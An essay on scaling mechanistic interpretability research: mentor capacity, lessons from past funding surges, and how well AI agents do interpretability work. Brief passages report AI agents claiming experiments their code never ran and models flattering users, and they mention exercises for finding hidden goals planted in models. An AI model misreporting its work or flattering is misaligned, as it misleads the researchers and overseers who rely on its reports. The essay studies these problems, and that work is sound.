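The founders of a field can't have had a mentor in it. Kidd describes Chris Olah and Nanda as prodigies, and says that when such people come to MATS, its main job is to get out of their way. But Nanda had worked with Olah before leading anything himself, so he had help. Olah is a better example of someone who managed without it, although he had colleagues at Google and OpenAI.

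The logit lens is a clearer case. It is a popular technique for reading a language model's provisional guess at the next word partway through its computation. A pseudonymous blogger called nostalgebraist introduced it in a 2020 LessWrong post. The work required only an open model, GPT-2, and someone who understood it well enough to try something simple. Hardly anyone had looked inside such models in this way, so there was a lot left to find. Beginners today have better tutorials and better open models, but most of the easy discoveries have been made.

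Groups of peers have also done well. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord. Anthropic's early interpretability team was partly a group of peers too, since few of its members came from the Circuits thread and the rest can't all have learned mainly from Olah. Those members did have plenty of computing power, colleagues to criticise their work, and in many cases experience in machine learning or another technical field.

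Nobody seems to have counted how many interpretability researchers did good work before they had a mentor. The known examples are few and mostly early. They may overstate how often people succeeded alone, because those who got nowhere left no papers. They may also understate how many people could succeed alone, because a talented beginner now has good reason to apply to MATS, and if she gets in, nobody will find out what she could have done without a mentor. Some MATS fellows said they would otherwise have worked without one, so some people would at least try.

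The self-taught researchers show that a mentor isn't strictly necessary, but they don't show that thousands of ordinary recruits could do without one. A funder could reasonably give some money to promising people working alone or in small groups, particularly since they would take very little of experienced researchers' time.

### How many people can one mentor supervise?

Nanda's eight fellows work in pairs and take up six hours of scheduled meetings a week, or an hour and a half per pair. At that rate, a full-time mentor could see 20 pairs in 30 hours and have a little time left to read their work. In practice, mentors have their own research, and some lead teams. A funder could pay them to supervise full-time, but would lose much of their research, and the mentors might gradually lose touch with the problems their fellows were working on.

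Some managers at AI companies supervise far more people. Kidd said that people at OpenAI were managing 10 to 20 others, and he believed that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. Spending an hour a week with each of 18 people takes nearly half of a 40-hour week. A team that large can work if most of its members are experienced, but it leaves the manager little time for a beginner who has misread a patching result and doesn't know it. According to Kidd, companies with such large teams look for recruits who can soon lead research and manage people.

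The MATS interviewees thought that the quality of supervision falls when a senior researcher takes on too many juniors, but MATS gives no number. Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, have the best data on this, from 309,654 scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience. For each trainee, they counted how many people the same mentor had trained within five years before or after. They called the largest quarter of groups big and the smallest quarter small. They then checked whether the trainee became a mentor, meaning that he or she trained at least one person within 25 years.

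In the 1990s, trainees from big groups were 30 to 40% less likely to stay in academia than trainees from small groups. But those from big groups who did stay went on to train more people and received more citations. The difference in who stayed remained when Xing and colleagues compared trainees who were similar in other ways, such as their own early publications and their mentor's output.

Xing and colleagues think the cause is a lack of attention from mentors. In big groups, trainees who later became mentors had written more papers with their own mentor than those who dropped out had, while in small groups there was no noticeable difference. This fits their explanation, but mentors may also have chosen to write papers with the trainees they thought most promising. Many of those who "dropped out" may have taken good jobs in industry, which in interpretability would often count as a success.

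A big group can still produce more mentors in total. Suppose a mentor trains five people and 40% of them become mentors, which makes two. If she trains ten and the rate is 35% lower, or 26%, she produces 2.6, so the five extra trainees add only 0.6 of a mentor. A funder who wants as many mentors as possible from a fixed number of veterans should accept the bigger group. But if more veterans were available, it would be better to split the ten trainees between two of them, which would produce four mentors.

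Other studies found no harm from crowding. Angrist and Diederichs found that the research produced by a university's graduates rose roughly in proportion to their number, and concluded that a programme could best increase its total impact by training more people. Times Higher Education reported that Waldinger had ruled out a rise in students per professor as the reason for the damage in Germany, but his ratio counted all mathematics students, and only about 8% of them took a doctorate. Neither study measured what happens when one adviser goes from four students to twelve. In economics, a minority of advisers do most of the advising, so some of the extra students in a larger class could be going to advisers who previously had few.

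Research managers can free up a mentor's time by taking over work that doesn't need a veteran's judgement, such as keeping a project on schedule. If a research manager takes over a share *s* of the time a mentor spends on each fellow, the mentor can supervise 1/(1 − *s*) times as many fellows in the same hours. Handing over half the work doubles the number of fellows, and handing over two-thirds triples it. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of *s*. It is probably higher for a fellow who keeps missing deadlines than for one who keeps choosing bad experiments.

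Kidd expects demand for research managers to grow, and says they are already the most sought-after recruits at organisations with about 10 to 30 staff. It is hard to find someone who is good with people and has enough research experience. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, which draws on a conversation with Kidd, adds that people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. It recommends recruiting project managers, people managers and executive coaches from outside AI safety. These recruits would need to learn something about AI safety research, but a funder could hire them from a much larger pool than the pool of potential mentors.

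## What happened in other sciences when money arrived suddenly?

A funding surge is a severalfold or larger rise in research money within a year or two. Few sciences have had one, and the expansion economists have studied most closely was gentler. Between 1998 and 2003, the US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion a year. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen (2008) put the real increase at 66%, because the cost of biomedical research also rose.

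The NIH made more and larger grants, and laboratories used the money to take on graduate students and postdocs, particularly postdocs born overseas. The results were disappointing. The number of biomedical papers American laboratories published each year was already rising before the doubling, and it did not start rising much faster. Biology and medicine also accounted for no larger a share of American scientific articles in 2005 than in 1995, although they were getting a larger share of the country's basic research budget. Freeman and Van Reenen admit that nobody can be certain whether slower growth in funding would have produced more. Papers also take years to appear, so some of the benefit may have come after their figures end.

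The worst trouble started after 2003, when the government more or less froze the NIH budget. By 2007 inflation had cut the budget's real value by 6.6% from its 2004 level, or by 10.9% using the price index for biomedical research. The NIH made 20% fewer new awards in 2006 than in 2003. Researchers sent in more applications because each one now had a worse chance, and by 2007 successful applicants were writing roughly two proposals for every award. The NIH also cut the number of principal investigators (scientists who run their own laboratories) on its own staff by 9%.

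Freeman and Van Reenen explain the crash with a model that economists normally use for factories. In the model, hiring depends on how fast a field is growing as well as on its size. Suppose a field of 1,000 researchers loses 50 a year and is growing by 200 a year, so it hires 250. Once it reaches its target size, it needs only 50 new people a year, and hiring falls by 80% even if nobody cuts the budget. Students who started a doctorate during the boom finish several years later and compete for a fifth as many openings.

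Rapid growth causes disruption, which many economic models treat as rising with the square of the growth. If adding *n* people in a year causes disruption of *kn*², then adding 500 people at once causes 250,000*k*, while adding 100 a year for five years causes 50,000*k* in total. Freeman and Van Reenen therefore recommend steady growth. They accept that a sharp increase is sometimes better, and a funder who expects powerful AI within a few years might reasonably tolerate the extra disruption. Such a funder might also care little about what happens to the field afterwards, but the recruits would care, and people who expect the money to run out will be slower to leave a secure job.

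More money also didn't help young scientists become independent. The average age at which a scientist first won the NIH's standard grant, the R01, rose from 35 in 1970 to nearly 43 in 2005. This rise had been going on for decades, and Freeman and Van Reenen don't blame the doubling for it, but the doubling didn't reverse it. The system gave money to established scientists, who hired juniors to work under them. AI safety already has many beginners and too few people who can lead, and a funder who paid only for more junior places would make that imbalance worse.

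### When a grant arrives late

Even a short gap in funding can make people leave a field for good. An R01 grant from the NIH lasts four or five years, and its holder can then apply to renew it. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) looked only at grants that the NIH eventually renewed. More than a fifth of these renewals between 2005 and 2018 came over 30 days late. Tham and colleagues used spending records from 33 universities to identify who worked in each laboratory, followed those people through tax and census data, and compared laboratories that had a gap with similar ones that did not.

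In laboratories with only one R01, a funding gap made people 3 percentage points more likely to disappear from American employment records, an increase of about 40%. Graduate students and postdocs were 6.1 points more likely to disappear. The effect lasted at least five years. About half of those who disappeared seem to have left the country, and 87% of them published less than before. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued, so most of them had not simply left for better-paid jobs in industry.

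The funding gap had no detectable effect on the employment of faculty, whose universities kept paying them, or of people in laboratories with more than one R01, which could pay them from another grant. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. People in a laboratory waiting for a decision don't know whether the money is coming, so they start looking for other work straight away. One laboratory head told the researchers about a technician who had taken another job by the time the grant arrived.

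A donor who saves money for a later surge should therefore take care that existing teams aren't lost in the meantime, because they include the people who would have to lead the expansion. A small team with one funder is most at risk, and a modest reserve or a second grant would protect it. Interpretability researchers who lost their funding would probably do better financially than the biologists did, since AI companies want their skills. Some would continue interpretability work there, but others would move to unrelated work.

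The threat of a funding cut alone may unsettle people. Agarwal's *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future in Academia* describes a National Bureau of Economic Research study of young scientists who were reconsidering academic careers, or whether to stay in the country, after recent disruptions to American science. Intentions are weaker evidence than tax records, because many people who consider leaving end up staying.

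### Higher pay for the same people

A funder who doesn't want to wait for students to finish their training can try to hire people who are already trained, but this can drive up pay. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the economist Austan Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that when the US government spent more on research, a significant part of the increase went into higher pay for scientists and engineers.

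Training takes years, so the number of qualified people hardly changes in the short run, whatever the salary. Economists call such a supply *inelastic*. Employers with new money compete for the people already qualified, and pay rises until some employers can no longer afford their staff. The new money therefore buys less extra research than its size suggests, and some of the researchers it pays for come from those employers.

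The split between pay and people depends on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which the workforce grows when pay rises by 1%. If the elasticity is constant and the funder pays for the whole field, doubling the salary budget has these effects:

| Elasticity of supply | More researchers | Higher pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 68% | 19% |

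These are only illustrations. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well government research spending works may be 30 to 50% too high. A programme that seemed to have bought 100 projects' worth of research may have bought only 67 to 77.

Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) gives more detail on Goolsbee's data, which ran from 1968 to 1994, when much federal research money went to the Pentagon. The salary gains went to aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, but not to mining and civil engineers, who had little to do with defence. This pattern makes it more likely that government money caused the gains. The article also claims that most of the money went into salaries instead of additional research, which is stronger than what Goolsbee wrote in his abstract.

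Later research is more favourable to government spending. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used changes in defence budgets to estimate how public funding affects private research. They found that a 10% increase in government-funded research in an industry or firm raised privately funded research there by 5 to 6%. Another version of the abstract, quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, puts the figure at 4.3% and adds that firms employed more researchers, rather than just raising researchers' pay. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, estimate that non-defence government research has returned 140 to 210% since the Second World War.

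I don't think these findings contradict Goolsbee's as much as they seem to.

The supply of researchers has time to adjust over several years, and an industry can also hire them from other industries, so its research workforce may grow even if the national total hardly changes. A funder who wants more interpretability research would be happy for researchers to move in from elsewhere.

The elasticity probably differs a lot between jobs in interpretability. The field is tiny compared with the software and AI industries, so it could hire several hundred more engineers without affecting what engineers earn. Research leads are much scarcer. If several funders bid for the same few dozen people, much of the money would go into raising their pay, and organisations would mostly be hiring team leaders away from one another.

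### Getting scientists to change direction

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, studied how much it costs to move established scientists to a new subject. The NIH sometimes sets aside money for a particular topic and invites applications. Myers compared the wording of these invitations with that of scientists' earlier papers and looked at who applied. He estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year (working paper abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, 2018).

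Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, gives an example of roughly this kind of move, in which a researcher developing a vaccine for one virus switches to a different virus but keeps the same laboratory animal and approach. Dinerstein also mentions a premium of about 65%, which doesn't fit the fourfold increase. The abstract of the published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), has no dollar figure and describes the switching costs only as large, so the million-dollar figure is best treated as a rough guide.

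Money had much less influence on which scientists applied than how close the topic was to their existing work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to the topic had about 100 times the effect on applying that being at the 80th percentile had. A funder would therefore do better to look for scientists already working on similar topics than to offer everyone else more money.

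Interpretability may be able to recruit more cheaply. An NIH applicant had perhaps a one in five chance of winning a grant, so an extra dollar of funding was worth only about 20 cents to them. A guaranteed salary is more persuasive. Most applicants also had a laboratory and a reputation to lose by leaving their old subject, unlike a doctoral student or a software engineer. Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. But Dinerstein reports that many of the scientists returned to their old interests when the grant ended.

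Giving established professors more money without specifying a topic is unlikely to change their research much. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors at major American research universities to imagine suddenly receiving a grant of randomly varied size and length. Those offered larger grants were more likely to say they would expand their current projects, while those offered smaller ones leaned towards less familiar work. But changing a grant's size or length by 15 to 30% changed the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The grants were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that funders have more influence through choosing whom to fund than through setting the terms of the grant.

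### The pivot to COVID-19

In 2020, scientists in almost every field began working on COVID-19 within months. Governments offered large sums, including about $18 billion for Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for vaccines and treatments, but many researchers switched because the problem was urgent and their normal work had stopped.

Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues examined how well such moves turn out in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, which appeared in Nature in 2025. They measured how far a paper was from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals cited in each. If **a** lists how often the author's earlier papers cited each journal, and **b** does the same for the new paper, the size of the pivot is

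1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

A pivot of 0 means a researcher's new paper cites the same mix of journals as her earlier work, and a pivot of 1 means it cites none of the same journals. For example, if 80% of her earlier references were to one journal and 20% to another, and her new paper divides its references equally between the two, the pivot is about 0.14.

They then checked whether each paper was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. This was true of 7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots and 2.2% of those with the largest, and the proportion fell steadily in between. They called this the *pivot penalty*. It has grown over the past five decades, and it appears in nearly every field, whatever the researchers' career stage or funding. COVID-19 papers as a group attracted many citations, but those whose authors had moved further from their earlier work did worse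 than the rest.

Scientists who change subject by choice may do so because their old work was going badly, which would make pivots look worse than they are. The pandemic is useful evidence partly because it gave successful researchers a reason to move as well. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the paper raised other doubts, including that the benefits of pivoting might take longer to show up and that journals are a questionable way to measure how far a researcher has moved.

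The objection about journals matters for interpretability. A neuroscientist who has spent years studying what information groups of brain cells carry would cite almost nothing familiar in her first paper on language models, so she would score close to 1, even though training a probe on a model is a lot like her earlier work. The penalty also applies mainly to the start of a move, because a second paper on the new subject is closer to the researcher's previous work than the first was. Hill and colleagues therefore give good reason to expect weak early results from a surge, but less reason to expect the recruits to stay weak.

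The most successful COVID-19 research came from people who barely had to change what they worked on. American regulators authorised the first vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Researchers had already spent years studying the spike protein of related coronaviruses and learning to make vaccines from messenger RNA. The new money paid for large trials and factories, and it produced results so quickly because much of the slow research was already done.

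### The Radiation Laboratory

The strongest case for a surge is the Radiation Laboratory, a wartime laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In September 1940 a British delegation brought the Americans a cavity magnetron, a device that produced radio waves about 10 centimetres long at far higher power than any American device could. Shorter waves made it possible to build radar small enough for an aircraft. The laboratory opened within weeks to develop this kind of radar. It started with a few dozen people and employed nearly 4,000 by 1945. Its staff grew roughly a hundredfold in five years, compared with twelvefold growth in interpretability between 2020 and 2025.

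The staff had a radar set on the roof detecting buildings across the river by early January 1941. By 1943, aircraft carrying 10-centimetre radar were helping to defeat German submarines in the Atlantic. The laboratory designed almost half of the radar deployed in the war, and manufacturers built about $1.5 billion worth of equipment to its designs. Most of that money paid for production, so the figure is a poor measure of what the research cost.

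Few of the first recruits knew anything about radar. Many were nuclear physicists, including the director, Lee DuBridge, who had run the physics department at the University of Rochester. But physicists who had built cyclotrons, the particle accelerators of the time, already had practical experience with powerful radio equipment and were used to getting unreliable apparatus to work. They also knew how to run a laboratory.

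A donor could not easily repeat the Radiation Laboratory's conditions. People came because of the war, without a bidding contest, and universities let them go. The laboratory started from a discovery that two physicists in Birmingham, John Randall and Harry Boot, had already made. In Nate Soares's terms, much of the serial work, which has to be done in sequence, was finished, and the rest could be split among many teams. People remember the laboratory because it succeeded, so it is a poor guide to how often such projects succeed.

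The radar case is strong evidence against the view that a field can grow only as fast as its veterans can train newcomers. The physicists learned radar largely from one another and from the equipment, with some help from the British. They could see whether a radar set detected an aircraft, and that feedback made up for the shortage of experienced teachers.

### How interpretability compares

Four things seem to separate the Radiation Laboratory and the vaccine projects from the NIH doubling: a supply of people with closely related skills, a clear goal, leaders who could already run research, and enough time. There are too few cases to tell how much each one mattered, or whether a surge could succeed with only three of them.

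Interpretability can recruit from a large pool of people. In 2025 the leading machine learning conferences accepted about 200 papers for every one on mechanistic interpretability, so the field could double by attracting a very small fraction of the researchers who publish there. Machine-learning engineers can already run the models and write the code. Physicists are used to building simple theories of complicated systems, and neuroscientists have long tried to infer what a network is doing from its activity. If the studies of pivots are any guide, the people to approach first are those who already study what models represent, even if they call it something else. Unlike the physicists of 1940, many of these people have very well-paid alternatives.

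Interpretability's goals are much less settled than those of the Radiation Laboratory, which began with a few specific devices to build. Interpretability researchers still disagree about what a good explanation of a model would look like. A large surge of money in 2023 might have put thousands of people to work on improving sparse autoencoders, which proved less useful than many had hoped. Parts of the field do have a clear test, such as Anthropic's hidden-goal exercise, where everyone could check the answer. A funder could set hundreds of teams similar problems, though a method that finds planted goals may miss ones that arise by accident.

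A field that grows suddenly needs fewer experienced leaders when its goals are clear. Someone who has run a good physics or machine-learning group could probably lead a team looking for hidden goals in models without years of interpretability experience, because the team would soon find out when it was wrong. Veterans would matter more for open-ended questions, where a mistaken explanation can look convincing for months, and outsiders who run laboratories well would not fully replace them.

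The Radiation Laboratory started with trained physicists and a working device. It produced a demonstration in a couple of months but took more than two years to have much effect on the war. The NIH's new graduate students needed most of a decade to become independent, if they ever did. A late funder with only two or three years to work with would have to rely almost entirely on people who were already scientists or engineers, and on methods that others had already developed.

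## Can software, written guides and AI systems do the work of mentors?

Interpretability researchers have turned much of their practical knowledge into free software. TransformerLens loads a language model and lets the user read or change its internal activity. NNsight does much the same for a wider range of models, including ones too large for the user's own computer. SAELens trains and loads sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The website Neuronpedia has pages for millions of SAE features, with examples of the text that activates each one. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of ready-made SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, and it added a set for Gemma 3 at the end of 2025. Anthropic open-sourced its circuit-tracing tools in 2025, which graph the features a model used to reach an answer and how those features affected one another.

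Neel Nanda began writing TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic, when he found the public tools frustrating for the kind of work he had done there. Ordinary software runs a model from start to finish, so a researcher who wanted to patch a component's output first had to find it in someone else's code, which was different for each type of model. Colleagues at Anthropic had already solved this problem. With TransformerLens, anyone can patch an output in a few lines of code that work on dozens of models. AI agents use it too, including the one in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), whose tools are built on it.

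Gemma Scope removed a more expensive step, training the SAE. Training a good one for a large model takes a lot of computing power and some skill in choosing the settings, and before 2024 most of the people who could do it worked for a few companies. Someone who only wants to use an SAE can now skip the training, type in a sentence and see which features respond. Improving on existing SAEs is still expensive. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* puts the cost of properly testing a single design change at $1,000 or more.

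Users of these tools have to decide for themselves which sentences to test. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for a feature that represents cats. One candidate responded strongly to sentences about cats, with a score of 33. But it also scored 44 on "copycat killer" and 25 on "catalytic converter", so it was detecting the letters c-a-t. The software would have shown these scores to anyone who entered the phrases, but someone had to think of trying "copycat".

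Ready-made tools can also influence what people study. It is much easier to use an SAE on a model that already has one, whether or not that model is the best choice for the question.

Published lists of problems help with another part of a mentor's job, which is choosing a project. Nanda's 2022 list had 200 problems graded by difficulty, so a beginner could start on a sensible one without knowing anyone in the field. The 2025 survey of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues is broader and more useful for planning a research programme. But lists go out of date. Nanda's came out about a year before SAEs became popular. A list also can't help someone three weeks into a project recognise that it is time to give up. And if 2,000 newcomers started at once from the same 200 problems, an average of ten people would be working on each.

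### AI as a tutor

In July 2025 Nanda told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that anyone trying to enter a field without using language models was making a mistake. He thought they were good at junior-level work and poor at expert-level work, which made them most useful for getting started. He advised learners to ask the model for exercises on a paper, or to summarise the paper in their own words and ask what they had missed, rather than simply ask for a summary. Because models tend to flatter, he suggested that learners pretend somebody else had written their own summary. In the same interview he called mentorship one of the most useful ways into research.

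Nanda also wrote in 2025 that his MATS fellows were strikingly better than those in the round six months earlier. He credited a good part of this to better language models, particularly for writing code. More people were also applying, and Nanda had more practice at choosing and supervising fellows, which may explain some of the improvement. The fellows may also have been producing more without learning more, since a model that writes the code improves a project whether or not the fellow understands it.

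Controlled experiments in other subjects have found that people can learn less when an AI assistant helps them. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students practising maths. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did about as well on the exam as those who had practised without a chatbot. In an experiment at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations did better than people who had the assistant do the work.

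Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with interpretability researchers. Both studies tested short-term learning with older models. A determined adult who follows Nanda's advice may also do much better than a teenager trying to finish a worksheet. Still, the studies are a reason not to judge trainees only by what they produce with AI.

An AI tutor could be useful without replacing a mentor. It could answer routine questions and, like a research manager, free up the mentor's time for more fellows. It would help least with knowledge that nobody has written down, such as an approach that a team tried last month and dropped.

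### AI as a researcher

Language models can also do interpretability research themselves. *Automating interpretability with agents* describes an AI agent that explains SAE features as a person using Neuronpedia would, by gathering examples, forming a hypothesis and testing it. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) added a second loop that looks for new features to explain. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* shares lessons from several months of such work, along with a free tool that lets agents run experiments in a notebook.

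Tan and colleagues tested how well AI agents can find the feature in a sparse autoencoder that matches a given concept. They gave ten agents 20 concepts each, such as Portuguese text or tax filings. For each concept, an agent could write its own test sentences, see which of the autoencoder's 131,072 features responded, and submit one feature. The researchers then compared this feature with one that experts had chosen. The best agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that respond to the right texts and ignore similar ones, scoring 93 out of 100 to the experts' 99.

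The agents did much worse at finding features that control what the model writes. The researchers tested each feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activity as it wrote. Adding a feature for Portuguese, for example, should make the model write in Portuguese. The best agent scored 31 on this test, compared with 58 for the experts' features. Across all the measures, the top two models, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5, scored 66 and 65, while the experts' features scored 86.

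Agents often misread their own results. When Opus 5 was looking for a Portuguese feature, it sensibly tried similar sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English. It then submitted a feature that had scored higher on the English sentence (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8). Opus 5 was also the agent that thought of trying "copycat". It could design a good control but couldn't be relied on to notice what the results meant.

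The experts' choice of feature isn't necessarily the best one. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* by using 84 small models whose inner workings come from known programs. One, for example, tracks the fraction of letters so far that are "x". The agent received the relevant components and had to work out what each one did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put 79% of the components in the right category, and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly described the model's overall task in 83% of cases. Descriptions of individual components were worse, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually began with a reasonable hypothesis and went wrong when testing it. Some of their test plans missed part of the hypothesis, and only 52% of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code succeeded.

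Ordinary models have no known program to compare with, so researchers often check whether an agent can reproduce a published finding. Haklay and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.1 on six published circuit analyses, and the agent's explanations looked competitive with the human ones. But one of the six covered how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence about Mary and John, and Claude could recite that circuit from memory, down to the individual components. Its explanations got much worse when the researchers scrambled most of the experimental results, so it was not relying on memory alone. An agent that designed its own experiments did no better overall than a model that received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanations in one pass.

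The published answers had problems too. Earlier researchers had labelled one component a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token (a word or part of a word) just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages and found that this token got the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that correctly disagreed with the published label would have lost marks.

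AI checks research better when it can run the code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had AI agents examine 30 interpretability projects, ten by people and twenty by AI. The agents found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts had found, plus 51 that the experts had missed. They agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checks, but on only about 45% when they couldn't run the code. Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility problem. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one expert judge, so it isn't clear how often two experts would have agreed.

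### Can AI judge what is worth doing?

Models seem to be weaker at research taste. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which one an experienced researcher had preferred. Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and no other model, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did clearly better than chance. Other experienced researchers chose it 77% of the time. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, so later models may well do better.

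The human figure of 77% covers only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident after a discussion and had rated the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. When the researchers first rated proposals on their own, they agreed only 53% of the time. Experts apparently share some taste, but mostly about the clearest cases.

*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* tests a narrower part of taste, planning the experiments that should follow a first result. It hid the follow-up experiments in four alignment papers and gave each model up to 64 guesses at what they were. Together, the models guessed all eight hidden findings in one paper but only two of seven in another. Fable 5 did no better than the smaller Sonnet 4.6 on any of the four. None of the papers was about interpretability. A model could also propose good experiments and still score badly, because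 it only got credit for the ones the researchers had run.

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 152 papers from a leading machine learning conference. The study measured how closely an AI's work resembled the human researchers' on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI scored 0.65 for writing up results, 0.36 for designing experiments and 0.29 for its best research idea. About 78% of its ideas combined pieces of the papers it had been given. This test also rewards resemblance instead of quality, and an idea that differs from the researchers' may be better.

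Si and colleagues mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was old by the time they published, because its training data ended before the publication of the papers it was asked to reproduce. A newer model might have had those papers in its training data. Tests of whether AI can reproduce human research will therefore tend to lag behind what the best models can do. The other results here also come from models that companies have since improved on, so they are better evidence of the mistakes AI makes than of how long it will keep making them.

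### Should a late funder buy computing or judgement?

If AI can supply research skill on demand, a late funder could spend most of its money on computing and hire far fewer people. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, from August 2026, is good evidence for this view, although it concerns alignment rather than interpretability. Claude agents looked for ways to make an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 safer. Within 60 hours they had closed 65% of its safety gap, mostly by refining published methods, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, 98% of the agents' proposals used the same published technique.

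Interpretability research shows signs of a similar speed-up. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a researcher who tries to break networks' parameters into simpler parts estimates that AI had recently made the work 1.5 to 2 times faster. The researcher expects better software around existing models to make it 3 to 5 times faster than a year earlier. These are one person's impressions, but much of the work was running experiments, looking at the graphs and adjusting the settings, the kind of routine that agents can take over.

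The opposing view is that good judges become more valuable as research becomes easier to produce. Chenhao Tan, who worked on the checking agents with Bai, argues in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that the main difficulty shifted in 2025 from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work. Agents sometimes reported experiments that their code had never run. If a thousand agents can each produce a plausible finding overnight, a funder needs someone who can tell which findings to believe.

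Barez and colleagues take this view in their survey of the field. They warn that if one model explains every feature, it can repeat the same mistake throughout, whereas human investigators are more likely to make different mistakes. They propose that people set the goals, investigate unusual cases and draw the conclusions, while AI does most of the searching and explaining. They also suggest that experts review a random sample of explanations, perhaps 5%, as a safeguard. Tan and colleagues' SAE has 131,072 features, so a 5% sample would be about 6,550 explanations. At five minutes each, an expert would need nearly 14 weeks of full-time work to review one SAE for one layer of one model.

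Barez and colleagues also report that current mechanistic tools have given AI investigators no clear advantage over questioning a model and studying its answers. If that remains true, a funder who buys computing may get useful safety research, but little of it will be interpretability.

For now, AI agents look ready to take over work when there is a reliable way to score the results, but other work still needs experienced people. The disagreement about late funding is therefore partly about how much of interpretability can be scored reliably.

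### Could a machine check an explanation?

Mathematics is the best example of what AI can do when results are easy to check. In 2026 AI systems resolved many famous open problems, and some of the proofs were written in a form that a program called Lean can check. Lean tests whether each step follows from the ones before it by fixed rules, so a person can confirm a proof without understanding it. Experts still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. But an AI can make a million failed attempts at a proof without wasting any expert's time, because Lean rejects them all.

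Interpretability has no equivalent of Lean. Software can check some kinds of claim quite well and others hardly at all:

| Claim | Possible check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The experiment gave these numbers | Run the code again | The numbers may not support the conclusion |
| A component does this job in a model made from a known program | Compare with the program | The method may fail on ordinary models |
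| Changing this component changes the answer | Repeat the change on new prompts | Prompts that nobody tried |
| This component tracks who receives the bottle | Test other explanations | An explanation that nobody thought of |
| The model has no hidden goal | Search for one, after testing the method on planted goals | Goals unlike the planted ones |

Part of the difficulty is that a proof covers every case, while an experiment covers only the prompts someone tried. Another part is that mathematicians can define a prime number exactly, but no definition settles whether a component that attends to the previous token 42% of the time is a previous-token head. Researchers could agree on a cut-off for software to apply, but somebody would still have to decide whether it was sensible.

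Haklay and colleagues tried a check that doesn't need a human answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping the relevant parameters between them should hardly affect the model's output. Software can use this to test whether an agent has grouped the right heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and groupings from published papers scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The test therefore detects something real, but it can't show what the heads in a group do.

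An imperfect checker may pass many more false findings than a funder expects. Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 findings, of which 50 are true, and an automated checker passes 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. It will pass 45 true findings and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of what it passes will be false. Bai and colleagues' experts took 2.2 hours on average to evaluate a project. At that rate, evaluating the 140 findings would take 308 hours instead of the 2,200 needed for all 1,000, but that is still nearly eight weeks of an expert's time.

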